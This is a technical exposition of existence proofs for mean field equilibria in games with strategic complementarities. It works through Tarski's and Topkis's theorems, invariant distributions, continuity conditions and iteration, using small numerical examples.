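*Markov distributional equilibrium dynamics in games with complementarities and no aggregate risk* (Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to games over time. An equilibrium consists of an initial distribution of types and actions and a law of motion that gives tomorrow's distribution for every distribution today. Players use the law of motion to form beliefs, and their optimal behaviour has to reproduce it. The equilibrium thus describes a path from any starting distribution, not just a steady state. In the motivating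 example, people invest part of their wealth and care how their wealth and consumption compare with those of the people they meet.

Complementarity between periods requires players to expect a higher distribution tomorrow when they see a higher one today. The paper therefore looks for equilibria among monotone laws of motion and proves that a greatest and a least equilibrium exist. Unlike in the one-period game, the existence theorem assumes continuity along monotone sequences. Iterating downwards from the greatest distribution and the greatest law of motion converges to the greatest equilibrium. The equilibrium law of motion has a steady state because it is monotone and the set of distributions is chain-complete.

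Without a lattice, the least and greatest equilibria still exist, but two equilibria may have no least equilibrium above both. For example, the identity map on distributions over $\{0,1\} \times \{0,1\}$ is monotone and every distribution is a fixed point, but there is no least fixed point above both $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the one-period games, the set of equilibria is chain-complete if everyone's best response is unique, and Balbus and co-authors do not expect more than that in general. A theorem published in 2013 stated that the equilibria of a class of large supermodular games form a complete lattice, but Balbus, Reffett and Wozny (2015) showed in *Monotone equilibria in nonatomic supermodular games. A comment* that it was incorrect.

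Which theorem applies also depends on how one describes an equilibrium. If the unknown is a function that assigns an action to each player, and these functions are ordered player by player, then even chains can fail to have a supremum, because an uncountable chain of measurable functions may have no measurable least upper bound. Markowsky's theorem then does not apply. Countable chains still have suprema, so the 2017 paper uses the Tarski–Kantorovich theorem instead, which again requires continuity along monotone sequences to prove existence.

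## The discounted game with a steady population: the existence proof step by step

In the messaging game, the response map is monotone because a higher share of adopters makes more players willing to adopt. In a game over time, monotonicity could fail at two further steps. A player chooses her action partly for its effect on later periods, so a higher population distribution must make higher actions more attractive after all those effects are counted. Her strategy must then lead to an invariant distribution, and a higher strategy must lead to a higher invariant distribution. Adlakha and Johari found conditions on the payoff, the kernel and the action sets that guarantee both, and proved that every anonymous stochastic game satisfying these conditions has a mean field equilibrium. Earlier existence theorems for stochastic games with complementarities, such as Laurent Curtat's of 1996, typically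 also needed Kakutani's theorem or a related one.

### What the game has to satisfy

States and actions are numbers from closed and bounded sets. The conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The payoff is bounded above and nondecreasing in the player's state $x$, and continuous in her action $a$ | A higher state is worth having, and a best action exists |
| The payoff is supermodular in $(x,a)$ and has increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$ | A higher own state and a higher population distribution each favour a higher action today |
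| The kernel is stochastically nondecreasing in $x$, $a$ and $f$ | A higher state, action or population distribution makes high states more likely tomorrow |
| The kernel is stochastically supermodular in $(x,a)$, has stochastically increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$, and is continuous in $a$ | The same reinforcement holds for the future part of the payoff |
| The feasible set $A(x)$ is nondecreasing in $x$, and so is the highest current payoff, $\max_{a \in A(x)} \pi(x,a,f)$ | A higher state does not push a player into lower actions or cost her money today |
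| From any $x$, $a$ and $f$, only countably many next states are possible | Dynamic programming raises no measurability problems |

Action sets are "nondecreasing" in the state if, whenever $a$ is feasible in state $x$ and $a'$ in a higher state $x'$, the larger of the two actions is feasible in $x'$ and the smaller in $x$. A higher state may therefore rule out some low actions. For example, a firm with a large plant ($x=1$) might have to pay for upkeep ($a=1$), while a firm with a small plant ($x=0$) cannot ($a=0$). If the payoff is $x-2a$, the large firm gets $-1$ and the small firm gets 0, which violates the second half of the condition on action sets. If the payoff is $x-0.5a$, the large firm gets 0.5 and the small firm still gets 0, so there is no violation.

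The conditions on the kernel are the hard ones to meet, because they concern the expected value of every bounded nondecreasing function, including functions that jump. Suppose the next state is $x+a$, with $x$ and $a$ equal to 0 or 1. The probability that the next state is at least 1 is then 1 for the pairs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 for (0,0). Supermodularity would require $1+0 \geq 1+1$, which is false. Simply adding the action to the state therefore violates the condition, although many games of this kind satisfy it after a change of variable.

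When the states and actions are finite in number, continuity in the action and countable noise hold automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2020) restates the definition for this case, and the remaining conditions are inequalities that one can check one by one.

### A kernel that qualifies

Adlakha and Johari's example of a suitable kernel is a mixture. Take two fixed distributions over states, a good one $G_1$ and a bad one $G_0$, where $G_1$ dominates $G_0$. The player's next state comes from $G_1$ with probability $q(x,a,f)$ and from $G_0$ otherwise. The expected value of a nondecreasing function $\varphi$ of the next state is then

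$$E_0[\varphi] + q(x,a,f)\,\big(E_1[\varphi] - E_0[\varphi]\big),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_0$ are the averages under the two distributions. The bracket is never negative, because $G_1$ dominates $G_0$. So if $q$ is nondecreasing, supermodular in $(x,a)$ and has increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$, the expected value has these properties too, whatever $\varphi$ is. A condition on infinitely many functions has become a condition on one. For nonnegative states and actions, Adlakha and Johari suggest

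$$q(x,a,f) = \frac{x+a+\eta(f)}{2x_{\max} + a_{\max}},$$

where $\eta(f)$ is the population's average state. Since $q$ is a sum of separate terms, the two conditions on differences hold with equality.

The mixture is restrictive because the current state affects the future only through the single number $q$. An unlucky firm at the top draws from the same $G_0$ as an unlucky firm at the bottom, so the mixture suits abrupt setbacks better than gradual wear.

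The following two-state game uses such a kernel. It resembles the workshop game, but equipment now lasts, and owners learn from one another. States and actions are 0 or 1, and $m$ is the share of the population in state 1. The payoff is $x(1+m) - 0.45a$, the discount factor is 0.9, and the chance of being in state 1 next period is

$$q(x,a,m) = 0.1 + \tfrac{4}{15}(x+a+m).$$

Adlakha and Johari's formula would here be $(x+a+m)/3$. This version squeezes it into the range from 0.1 to 0.9 so that no one gets stuck in a state. The good distribution is a point mass at 1, and the bad one is a point mass at 0. The payoff rises with $x$ and has separate state and action parts, and a higher $m$ raises the gain from being in state 1, so the game meets all the conditions.

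### The value of a higher state rises with the population

A player who assumes that the population stays at $f$ solves the Bellman equation. Because payoffs are bounded and continuous in the action, the maximum exists in every state. A player who picks a maximising action in each state cannot gain from randomising or from conditioning on the past. The set $B(f)$ of optimal oblivious strategies is therefore not empty.

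The next claim is that the value $V(x \mid f)$ is nondecreasing in $x$ and has increasing differences in $x$ and $f$. One cannot read this off the Bellman equation, since $V$ appears on both sides. Value iteration gets around the difficulty. Start from $V_0 = 0$ and compute

$$V_{k+1}(x \mid f) = \max_{a \in A(x)} \left\{ \pi(x,a,f) + \beta \int_X V_k(x' \mid f)\, P(dx' \mid x,a,f) \right\}.$$

The function $V_k$ is the value of a game that ends after $k$ periods, and it converges to $V$ as $k$ grows. The starting function, $V_0 = 0$, has both properties. If each round preserves them, every $V_k$ has them, and so does $V$, because limits preserve weak inequalities.

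Each round takes an average over next states and then a maximum over actions. With two states the average is easy to follow. Raising a player's state and action from $(x,a)$ to $(x',a')$ raises the expected continuation value by

$$\big[q(x',a',f) - q(x,a,f)\big] \cdot \big[V_k(1 \mid f) - V_k(0 \mid f)\big].$$

Both brackets are nonnegative and do not fall with $f$. For the first, this is because the kernel is nondecreasing and has increasing differences, and for the second, it is because $V_k$ has the two properties assumed. Their product therefore does not fall with $f$ either. If the value were decreasing in the state, the second bracket would be negative, and a larger first bracket would lower the product. This is why the theorem needs higher states to be valuable as well as complementary. With more than two states, the same reasoning works in two stages, first changing $f$ in the value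 and then in the kernel.

Adding the current payoff gives the whole expression to be maximised, $W(x,a,f)$. It is supermodular in $(x,a)$ and has increasing differences in $(x,a)$ and $f$, since sums preserve both properties.

Maximisation preserves increasing differences by an exchange of actions. Take states $x \leq x'$ and distributions $f \leq f'$. Let $b$ be optimal in the low state against the high distribution, and $c$ in the high state against the low distribution. Write $\underline{a}$ for the smaller of these two actions and $\overline{a}$ for the larger. Since $(x',c)$ is at least as high as $(x,\underline{a})$, increasing differences give

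$$W(x',c,f) - W(x,\underline{a},f) \leq W(x',c,f') - W(x,\underline{a},f').$$

Supermodularity at $f'$ gives

$$W(x,b,f') + W(x',c,f') \leq W(x',\overline{a},f') + W(x,\underline{a},f').$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

$$W(x,b,f') + W(x',c,f) \leq W(x',\overline{a},f') + W(x,\underline{a},f).$$

The left-hand side equals $V_{k+1}(x \mid f') + V_{k+1}(x' \mid f)$ by the choice of $b$ and $c$. The right-hand side is at most $V_{k+1}(x' \mid f') + V_{k+1}(x \mid f)$, because the larger action is feasible in the higher state and the smaller action is feasible in the lower one. Rearranging shows that $V_{k+1}$ has increasing differences in $x$ and $f$.

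It remains to check that $V_{k+1}$ is nondecreasing in $x$. Suppose a player moves to a higher state. If her old optimal action is still feasible, she can keep it and do at least as well. If that action is no longer feasible, every action feasible in the new state is higher than it. She can then choose the one with the highest current payoff, which is at least her old current payoff by the condition on action sets. Since her state and action are both higher, her expected value from the next period on is also at least as high. This step requires actions to be numbers, because two actions with several components need not be comparable.

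In the two-state game, acting adds $4/15$ to the chance of state 1 whatever the player's current state. The best action is thus the same in both states, and its cost cancels from the difference $\Delta_k = V_k(1 \mid m) - V_k(0 \mid m)$. Since $0.9 \times 4/15 = 0.24$,

$$\Delta_{k+1} = 1 + m + 0.24\,\Delta_k.$$

The successive differences are $1+m$, $1.24(1+m)$, $1.2976(1+m)$ and so on, all of them increasing in $m$, and they converge to $\Delta = (1+m)/0.76$.

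Here the player believes that the population stays the same over time, so a change in $f$ applies to every period at once. Balbus and colleagues call the complementarities in such equilibria "essentially static by definition".

### Topkis's theorem: the highest and lowest optimal actions rise

Donald Topkis proved that if $W$ has the properties just established and the feasible sets are nondecreasing, then the set of maximising actions is nondecreasing in $(x,f)$, in the same sense as for feasible sets.

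The proof is short when actions are numbers. Let $a$ be optimal at $(x,f)$ and $a'$ at a higher $(x',f')$. The claim is that the larger action is optimal at the higher point and the smaller action at the lower point. This is immediate if $a \leq a'$, so suppose $a > a'$. Both actions are feasible in both states. Since $a$ is optimal at $(x,f)$, the gain from moving up from $a'$ to $a$ is at least zero there, and it is no smaller at $(x',f')$. But $a'$ is optimal at $(x',f')$, so the gain there is at most zero. The gain is therefore zero at both points, and both actions are optimal at both.

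Let $\overline{p}(f)$ be the strategy that picks the highest optimal action in every state, and $\underline{p}(f)$ the one that picks the lowest. By Topkis's theorem, both strategies are nondecreasing in the player's own state and in $f$. This need not hold for other optimal strategies, because a player who is indifferent in several states can break ties so that her action falls as her state rises.

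In the two-state game, acting is worthwhile when $0.24\,\Delta \geq 0.45$, that is, when

$$1 + m \geq \frac{0.45 \times 0.76}{0.24} = 1.425, \quad \text{or } m \geq 0.425.$$

Nobody acts below this threshold, and everybody acts above it. At the threshold, $\overline{p}$ prescribes acting in both states and $\underline{p}$ prescribes acting in neither. Acting only in state 0 is also optimal at the threshold, and this strategy is decreasing in the state.

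Economists had already taken this route to monotone decisions. Prescott and Hopenhayn (1992), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Stationary Distributions for Dynamic Economies*, applied Topkis's theory to dynamic optimisation and gave conditions under which optimal decisions rise with the state and make the state itself follow a monotone process. Adlakha and Johari's exchange of actions follows one of their lemmas, with the population distribution $f$ as a new variable. For games in which players choose when to stop, *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* (2026) obtains monotone responses from stochastic equations for a player's value instead of from Topkis's theorem.

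### The first use of Tarski: invariant distributions

Now fix a conjecture $f$ and a strategy $\mu$ that is nondecreasing in the state. If the players' states currently have distribution $g$, one period of play turns it into

$$Q_{\mu,f}(g)(S) = \int_X P(S \mid x, \mu(x), f)\, g(dx).$$

The conjecture $f$ stays fixed inside the kernel while $g$ varies. An invariant distribution is a fixed point of $Q_{\mu,f}$.

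This map is monotone in $g$. A player in a higher state has a stochastically higher next state, both because of the state itself and because $\mu$ gives her an action at least as high. This comparison between single states is enough because, as *Monotone Mixing and Distribution Dynamics* (2026) notes, a kernel preserves stochastic dominance between distributions exactly when it sends higher states to higher distributions.

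This property can fail if the strategy decreases with the state. Suppose a player's chance of being in state 1 tomorrow is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the player acts today and 0.1 if the player is in state 1 today. If players act only in state 0, their chance of being in state 1 tomorrow is 0.6 from state 0 and 0.2 from state 1. A population with more players in state 1 today would therefore have fewer there tomorrow.

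For a nondecreasing $\mu$, Tarski's theorem applies, since the distributions on a closed and bounded set of numbers form a complete lattice. The strategy therefore has a greatest and a least invariant distribution. The idea of using Tarski's theorem this way comes from Prescott and Hopenhayn. It suits this problem because an optimal strategy often has jumps, and an upward jump preserves monotonicity. The usual proof that an invariant distribution exists requires a kernel that is continuous in the state. It fails if, for example, a firm invests nothing below some size and a great deal above it, because the firm's prospects then change abruptly at the cutoff.

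This step relies on the completeness of the lattice. *Compressibility and Stochastic Stability of Monotone Markov Chain* (2024) gives an example of a monotone process with no invariant distribution. Its states are $1/n$ and $-1/n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and each period the process moves from $1/n$ to $1/(n+1)$ or from $-1/n$ to $-1/(n+1)$. It has a highest state, 1, and a lowest, $-1$, but every path converges to 0, which is not among the states. Adding 0 makes the set of states closed, and if the process stays at 0 once there, a point mass at 0 is invariant.

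At the other extreme, a process in which nobody ever moves is monotone, and every distribution is invariant under it. Uniqueness needs some mixing. *A Note on the Stability of Monotone Markov Chains* (2024) gives a condition in terms of order. Start two independent copies of the process, one above the other. If, from any such starting points, there is a positive chance that at some later date the copy that started higher is no longer above the other, then on a closed and bounded interval there is exactly one invariant distribution, and the process converges to it from every start. In the two-state game each player has at least a 0.1 chance of moving to either state, so the condition holds. If everyone takes action $a$, the invariant share $g$ solves

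$$g = 0.1 + \tfrac{4}{15}(g + a + m), \quad \text{hence} \quad g = \frac{1.5 + 4(a+m)}{11}.$$

### Higher strategies give higher invariant distributions

Let $\overline{d}(\mu,f)$ and $\underline{d}(\mu,f)$ be the greatest and least invariant distributions. Both rise when $\mu$ and $f$ rise, as long as the strategies compared are nondecreasing in the state.

The greatest and least fixed points of $Q_{\mu,f}$ are nondecreasing in $\mu$ and $f$ because of how Tarski's proof constructs them. The greatest is the supremum of all $g$ with $g \leq Q_{\mu,f}(g)$. If we replace $\mu$ and $f$ by a higher strategy and a higher distribution, $Q_{\mu,f}(g)$ does not fall for any $g$, because the kernel is nondecreasing in the action and in $f$. Every $g$ that satisfied the inequality still satisfies it, so the supremum cannot fall. The least fixed point is the infimum of all $g$ with $Q_{\mu,f}(g) \leq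 g$. Raising $\mu$ and $f$ can only remove elements from this set, so its infimum cannot fall either.

The argument does not apply to the invariant distributions in between. Some of these may disappear when the parameter changes, so in general one cannot follow them upwards.

### The second use of Tarski: equilibrium

Take the highest optimal strategy against $f$ and then its greatest invariant distribution, and do the same at the bottom:

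$$\overline{\Phi}(f) = \overline{d}\big(\overline{p}(f), f\big), \qquad \underline{\Phi}(f) = \underline{d}\big(\underline{p}(f), f\big).$$

If $f$ rises, $\overline{p}(f)$ rises by Topkis's theorem. The higher strategy and the direct effect of $f$ on the kernel both raise the greatest invariant distribution. So $\overline{\Phi}$ is a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself, and it has a fixed point by Tarski's theorem. At such a point $f$, the strategy $\overline{p}(f)$ is optimal against $f$, and $f$ is invariant under it, so the pair is a mean field equilibrium. The same argument applies to $\underline{\Phi}$, which proves the theorem.

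One can also fold the two uses of Tarski into one, with a one-period map like Light and Weintraub's. Let

$$\overline{R}(f) = Q_{\overline{p}(f),f}(f)$$

be the distribution after a single period of play under the highest optimal strategy. This map is monotone as well, so one application of Tarski's theorem proves existence, with no need to compute an invariant distribution for every conjecture. Lee and colleagues update the population in this way, one period at a time, in their algorithms.

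In the two-state game, nobody acts when $m < 0.425$, so the response is $(1.5+4m)/11$. Setting this equal to $m$ gives $7m = 1.5$, so the fixed point is $m = 3/14 \approx 0.214$. When $m > 0.425$, everybody acts, the response is $(5.5+4m)/11$, and the fixed point is $m = 11/14 \approx 0.786$. Each fixed point lies in the range where its formula applies, so both are equilibria.

The response to a given conjecture is less extreme than in the workshop game, where the map was flat on each side of the jump. Here a conjecture of 0.3 leads to a response of about 0.245, which is above the equilibrium at 0.214 because the kernel still includes the spillover from a population at 0.3.

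The greatest equilibrium is not necessarily the best one for players. They earn on average $m(1+m) - 0.45 \approx 0.953$ per period in the high equilibrium and 0.260 in the low one. If we subtract $2m$ from everyone's payoff, say because current equipment pollutes, a player cannot influence this term, so her decisions and both equilibria stay the same, and the game still meets every condition. But the average payoff is now lower in the high equilibrium, at about $-0.618$, than in the low one, at about $-0.168$. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the gains from a higher state and a higher action do not fall as $f$ rises, even if the payoff itself does.

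### Why the proof works with the extremes

The response map $\Phi$ is set-valued, but Tarski's theorem is about single-valued maps. Lin Zhou extended it to set-valued maps in 1994. His theorem requires, among other things, that each set the map produces contain the supremum and infimum of any two of its members.

Invariant distributions can violate this requirement even when the strategy is unique. Suppose there are four states, 0 to 3. Players in states 0 and 3 stay there, while players in states 1 and 2 move to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. This process is monotone. One invariant distribution puts half the population in state 0 and half in state 3, with cumulative values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Another puts half in state 1 and half in state 2, with cumulative values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Their supremum takes the smaller cumulative value at each state, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it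 puts half the population in state 1 and half in state 3. This distribution is not invariant, because half of the players in state 1 move to state 2 in the next period. The least invariant distribution above both puts a quarter in state 1, a quarter in state 2 and half in state 3.

By Tarski's theorem, the invariant distributions form a complete lattice in this second sense, with bounds taken among the invariant distributions themselves, so there is a greatest and a least one. Adlakha and Johari always select one of these, which gives them single-valued maps and avoids the need for Zhou's theorem. Choosing the extreme optimal strategies also allows the first use of Tarski's theorem, which is not possible with intermediate optimal strategies that decrease as the state increases, as some may.

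As in the messaging game, the extremes can miss equilibria in between. In the two-state game the extreme selections jump from about 0.291 to 0.655 at $m = 0.425$. A player is indifferent there, so suppose that everyone acts with probability $p$ in both states. The formula for the invariant share still applies with $p$ in place of $a$, and it returns 0.425 when

$$1.5 + 4(p + 0.425) = 11 \times 0.425, \quad \text{or } p = 0.36875.$$

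This third equilibrium, in which players act with probability about 0.369, lies between the other two. It is not a fixed point of either $\overline{\Phi}$ or $\underline{\Phi}$. Strategies without randomisation do not produce it either. Acting only in state 1 leads to a share of about 0.457, and acting only in state 0 leads to a share of 0.48.

Randomisation of a fixed size does not restore the middle equilibrium. Lee and colleagues study *trembling-hand* equilibria, in which a player chooses one main action in each state but takes each of the others with a small fixed probability. She allows for this when she computes her values. They prove that such equilibria exist under the same order conditions. If players in the two-state game take the unintended action 10 per cent of the time, the threshold remains 0.425, and the outer equilibria move inwards to about 0.271 and 0.729. The middle equilibrium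 would need players to act 36.9 per cent of the time, but a trembling player acts either 10 or 90 per cent of the time in each state. Acting 10 per cent of the time in one state and 90 per cent in the other does not give a share of 0.425 either.

### Which equilibria lie between the extremes

Let $\overline{f}$ be the greatest fixed point of $\overline{\Phi}$ and $\underline{f}$ the least fixed point of $\underline{\Phi}$. Adlakha and Johari prove that $\underline{f} \leq f \leq \overline{f}$ for every equilibrium $(\mu,f)$ in which $\mu$ is nondecreasing in the state.

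We first prove the upper bound. The strategy $\mu$ never prescribes a higher action than $\overline{p}(f)$. Both strategies are nondecreasing, so the greatest invariant distribution under $\mu$ is no higher than the one under $\overline{p}(f)$, which is $\overline{\Phi}(f)$. The equilibrium distribution $f$ is invariant under $\mu$, so $f \leq \overline{\Phi}(f)$. The greatest fixed point of a monotone map is the supremum of all points that the map does not lower, so $f \leq \overline{f}$. The lower bound follows in the same way.

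The proof needs this restriction because it can compare the invariant distributions of the two strategies only if both strategies are nondecreasing. If $\mu$ decreases with the state, the map $Q_{\mu,f}$ need not be monotone, and the earlier results do not apply to its invariant distributions. Adlakha and Johari therefore warn that their extreme equilibria need not be extreme among all equilibria, and they prove the bounds only for nondecreasing strategies. The restriction matters only when players are indifferent between best responses, since a unique best response must be $\overline{p}(f)$, which is nondecreasing.

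Even then, a more direct comparison appears to give the same bounds. Apply each strategy for one period to $f$ itself. In every state $\overline{p}(f)$ prescribes an action at least as high as $\mu$ does, and the kernel is nondecreasing in the action, so

$$f = Q_{\mu,f}(f) \leq Q_{\overline{p}(f),f}(f).$$

The rest of the argument requires $\overline{p}(f)$ to be nondecreasing but assumes nothing about how $\mu$ varies with the state. The map $Q_{\overline{p}(f),f}$ is monotone and does not lower $f$, so its greatest fixed point, $\overline{\Phi}(f)$, is at least $f$. Hence $f \leq \overline{f}$ again. The argument also covers players who randomise among optimal actions, since each of those actions is at most the highest one. In the two-state game, the randomised equilibrium at 0.425 lies between 3/14 and 11/14.

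### Players who react to actions, and players of different types

The proof needs one more step when payoffs and transitions depend on other players' actions instead of their states. The conjecture is then a distribution $\alpha$ of actions. A player's optimal strategies rise with $\alpha$ as before, and so do the greatest and least invariant distributions of states. The extra step converts the strategy and the distribution of states back into a distribution of actions. This step preserves the order because the strategy is nondecreasing. If more players are in high states, and players in each state choose actions at least as high, the distribution of actions rises. Adlakha and Johari then apply Tarski's theorem to distributions of actions.

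The theorem also extends to a population with finitely many types of player, each with its own payoff and kernel, provided every type satisfies the conditions. An equilibrium then consists of a strategy and a distribution of states for each type. Lists of distributions, ordered type by type, still form a complete lattice, because the supremum of a set of lists can be taken separately for each type. If a single player has two state variables, however, the unknown is a joint distribution, and joint distributions may not form a lattice.

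## Which steps need continuity, and of what kind

Tarski's theorem does not require continuity, but other parts of the existence proof do. Adlakha and Johari's 2010 preprint assumes that the payoff and the kernel are continuous in the player's action. The 2013 journal version assumes joint continuity in the state, action and population distribution. The 2010 assumption is slightly too weak to guarantee that a best action exists, and the 2013 assumption is stronger than existence requires.

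### A best action must exist

The preprint argues that a best action exists because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is continuous in the action, but its reasons don't guarantee this continuity. They are that the payoff is continuous in the action, the value function is bounded, and the distribution of the next state changes continuously with the action in the sense of weak convergence. Weak convergence guarantees only that averages of bounded *continuous* functions converge, and the value function may be discontinuous.

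The following game, which is not in the paper, shows that the gap matters. States and actions are numbers in $[0,1]$, and the next state is the action chosen today. The payoff is $1-a$ in states above $1/2$ and $-a$ in other states. The discount factor is 0.9, and the other players have no influence. This game meets every condition of the preprint's theorem. The payoff rises with the state and is the sum of a state part and an action part, a higher action leads to a higher next state, and each action leads to only one next state.

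Let $C$ be the value of starting in a low state. A high state is worth $1+C$, because today's state affects only today's payoff. An action $a$ above $1/2$ therefore gives

$$-a + 0.9\,(1+C),$$

which rises towards $0.4 + 0.9\,C$ as $a$ falls to $1/2$. At $a = 1/2$ itself, the next state is low and the total drops to $-0.5 + 0.9\,C$. The best action at or below $1/2$ is 0, which gives only $0.9\,C$. Hence $C = 0.4 + 0.9\,C$, so $C = 4$. A player who always chooses $1/2 + \varepsilon$ earns $4 - 10\varepsilon$. She can get as close to 4 as she likes, but no strategy earns exactly 4. Since no strategy is optimal, the game has no mean field equilibrium, and the preprint's theorem needs a further assumption.

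If the payoff is instead $1-a$ at and above $1/2$, the action $1/2$ earns the full 0.4 per period. Choosing it in every state is optimal, and everyone being in state $1/2$ is an equilibrium. The payoff still jumps, but it now takes the higher value at the jump. A function is *upper semicontinuous* if its value at each point is at least as high as any limit of its values at nearby points. Such a function has a maximum on every closed and bounded set. For a nondecreasing function of one variable, upper semicontinuity is the same as continuity from the right.

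One can therefore repair the theorem without ruling out jumps. Assume that, for each population distribution, the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the state and action together, the kernel is continuous in both, and the feasible actions are the same in every state. Value iteration then preserves upper semicontinuity, because if $V_k$ is upper semicontinuous, so is its average over next states, and so is the maximum over actions that defines $V_{k+1}$. The functions $V_k$ converge uniformly to $V$, so $V$ is upper semicontinuous and the maximum in the Bellman equation exists.

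The preprint's own conditions are enough in some games. With finitely many states, every function of the state is continuous, so the gap does not arise. Nor does it arise for the mixture kernels described earlier, because the expected value of $V$ is then one constant plus $q(x,a,f)$ times another. This is continuous in $a$ whenever $q$ is, even if $V$ is discontinuous.

The proof also needs a highest and a lowest optimal action. Suppose a player can choose any action in $[0,1]$ and gets the same payoff from each, except that she pays a fine for choosing 1. Every action below 1 is optimal, so there is no highest optimal action. Upper semicontinuity also rules out this example, because the payoff at 1 is below the limit of the payoffs just below 1. Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2022) state the requirement in terms of order in *A Unifying Framework for Submodular Mean Field Games*. In their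 abstract version, a best response must exist, and the limit of an increasing or decreasing sequence of best responses to the same conjecture must also be a best response.

In continuous time, a player may have no optimal control even when action sets are closed and bounded and costs are continuous. Suppose that a player's state starts at 0 and moves up or down at speed 1, and that her cost at each instant is the square of her state. Staying at 0 would minimise her cost, but she has to keep moving. She can always lower her cost by alternating faster between up and down, so no control is optimal. *Submodular Mean Field Games*, where players minimise costs, gives two ways to guarantee an optimum. One is to assume a convex set of controls, a strictly convex control cost and a state that responds linearly to the control. The other is to allow *relaxed controls*, which let a player use a mixture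 of actions at each instant, such as half up and half down. In both cases, costs need only be lower semicontinuous in the state and control, the counterpart of upper semicontinuity for payoffs.

### Jumps in the population distribution

Existence does not require payoffs to be continuous in the conjecture $f$. Each player optimizes with $f$ held fixed, so a best action can exist even if payoffs jump as $f$ changes. Tarski's theorem requires the response map to preserve the order between conjectures, but not to be continuous. *Submodular Mean Field Games* makes this point explicitly for its continuous-time model and includes an example in which the cost jumps as the population's average state changes.

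Suppose payoffs in the two-state game jump, so that current equipment earns 1 when fewer than half of the players have it and 2 otherwise, perhaps because customers adopt a common standard at that point. The rest of the game stays the same. Acting is then worth $0.24/0.76 \approx 0.316$ below $m = 0.5$ and twice that, about 0.632, from 0.5 upwards. Since acting costs 0.45, players act only when $m$ is at least 0.5. The outer equilibria at $3/14$ and $11/14$ remain, consistent with Tarski's theorem, which guarantees at least one equilibrium. The middle equilibrium disappears because no conjecture leaves players indifferent.

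Kakutani's theorem does not apply to this game, even if players can randomise, because the graph of the response map is not closed. As the conjecture rises to 0.5, the response approaches $3.5/11 \approx 0.318$, but at 0.5 the only response is $7.5/11 \approx 0.682$.

Reversing the jump, so that current equipment earns 2 when $m < 0.5$ and 1 when $m \ge 0.5$, leaves the game with no equilibrium. If $m < 0.5$, everybody acts and the only candidate for an equilibrium is $m = 11/14$, which is above the threshold. If $m \ge 0.5$, nobody acts and the only candidate is $m = 3/14$, which is below it. Randomisation does not help because, unlike in the shortcut game, nobody is ever indifferent. A proof for games without complementarities therefore has to assume some continuity in the distribution, whereas a proof using Tarski's theorem restricts the direction of the jumps instead.

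Dianetti and colleagues draw the same comparison for discrete-time games with finitely many states. Earlier existence theorems also cover their simple models, but only when costs depend continuously on the distribution. Existence therefore does not require the joint continuity assumed in the 2013 journal version, although continuity in the distribution affects how well an equilibrium describes a finite population.

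### Invariant distributions when behaviour jumps

Once players have a strategy, the next step is to find an invariant distribution. The standard existence theorem, due to Nikolay Krylov and Nikolay Bogoliubov, assumes that the state space is compact and that the distribution of the next state depends continuously on the current state. The proof starts the process from any state and averages its distributions over the first $n$ periods. One more period of play changes this average by at most order $1/n$. Some subsequence of the averages converges because the state space is compact, and its limit is invariant because the transitions are continuous.

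An optimal strategy with a cutoff can break the last step. Suppose that a firm of size $x$ in $[0,1]$ grows or shrinks to $1/4 + x/2$, plus another $1/4$ if it invests, and that it invests when its size is at least $1/2$. Its next size is

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac14 + \tfrac{x}{2} & \text{if } x < \tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{2} & \text{if } x \geq \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The size depends continuously on the previous size and on investment, but the strategy jumps at $1/2$, so $T$ is discontinuous. Starting from 0, the firm's size goes through 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, approaching $1/2$. The averages over time converge to a point mass at $1/2$. This distribution is not invariant, because a firm of size $1/2$ grows to $3/4$. Since $T$ is monotone, Tarski's theorem still gives an invariant distribution, which is a point mass at 1. It is the only one, because every firm below size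 1 grows.

Prescott and Hopenhayn proved in 1992 that a monotone kernel has an invariant distribution if the state space is compact, has a least state, and has an order that is preserved under limits. The kernel need not be continuous, and the state can have several components. The theorem follows from the earlier argument of climbing along a chain, here starting from a point mass at the least state.

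A process that is neither monotone nor continuous may have no invariant distribution. Let a process on $[0,1]$ move from $x$ to $x/2$ when $x$ is positive, and from 0 to 1. No state leads to 0, so an invariant distribution would put no mass on 0. Only 0 leads to a state above $1/2$, so it would put no mass on $(1/2,1]$ either. States in $(1/4,1/2]$ are reached only from $(1/2,1]$, so they would also have no mass. Repeating this step for $(1/8,1/4]$ and each smaller interval shows that the distribution would have no mass anywhere, which is impossible.

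Even where the Krylov–Bogoliubov theorem applies, it guarantees only that an invariant distribution exists, but the equilibrium proof requires one that increases with the strategy and the conjecture.

### Where iteration stops short

Tarski's theorem gives no practical way to compute an equilibrium. The obvious method is to start with everyone in the lowest state and iterate. Adlakha and Johari study two versions. In one, each round applies the map $\underline{\Phi}$, which requires the invariant distribution that the current strategy would produce. In the other, which they call *myopic learning dynamics*, players observe the current distribution, assume it will last, and play the lowest optimal strategy for one period. Under the order conditions, both versions produce increasing sequences of distributions and strategies, which converge without any continuity in $f$. But Adlakha and Johari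 show that the limit is an equilibrium only under joint continuity.

The map $T$, here the response map of a messaging game, shows why convergence is not enough. A quarter of the players always adopt the app. Half have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and, as before, adopt if the share of adopters is at least their cost. The last quarter want group calls, which the provider switches on once half of the population has joined. They gain 1 from adopting if group calls are available and lose 1 otherwise. The response to a conjectured share $s$ is then $T(s)$.

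Starting from 0, the shares again approach $1/2$. A program that stops when two successive shares differ by less than 0.001 would stop after nine rounds, at about 0.499. But neither this share nor $1/2$ is an equilibrium. If half of the population adopts, group calls become available and the response is $3/4$. The only equilibrium is 1. Applying the map to the limit reveals the error, and iterating again from $1/2$ gives 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which converges to 1. *Submodular Mean Field Games* notes that the iteration can start from any conjecture comparable with its own response, and that it then leads to an equilibrium if the costs are continuous.

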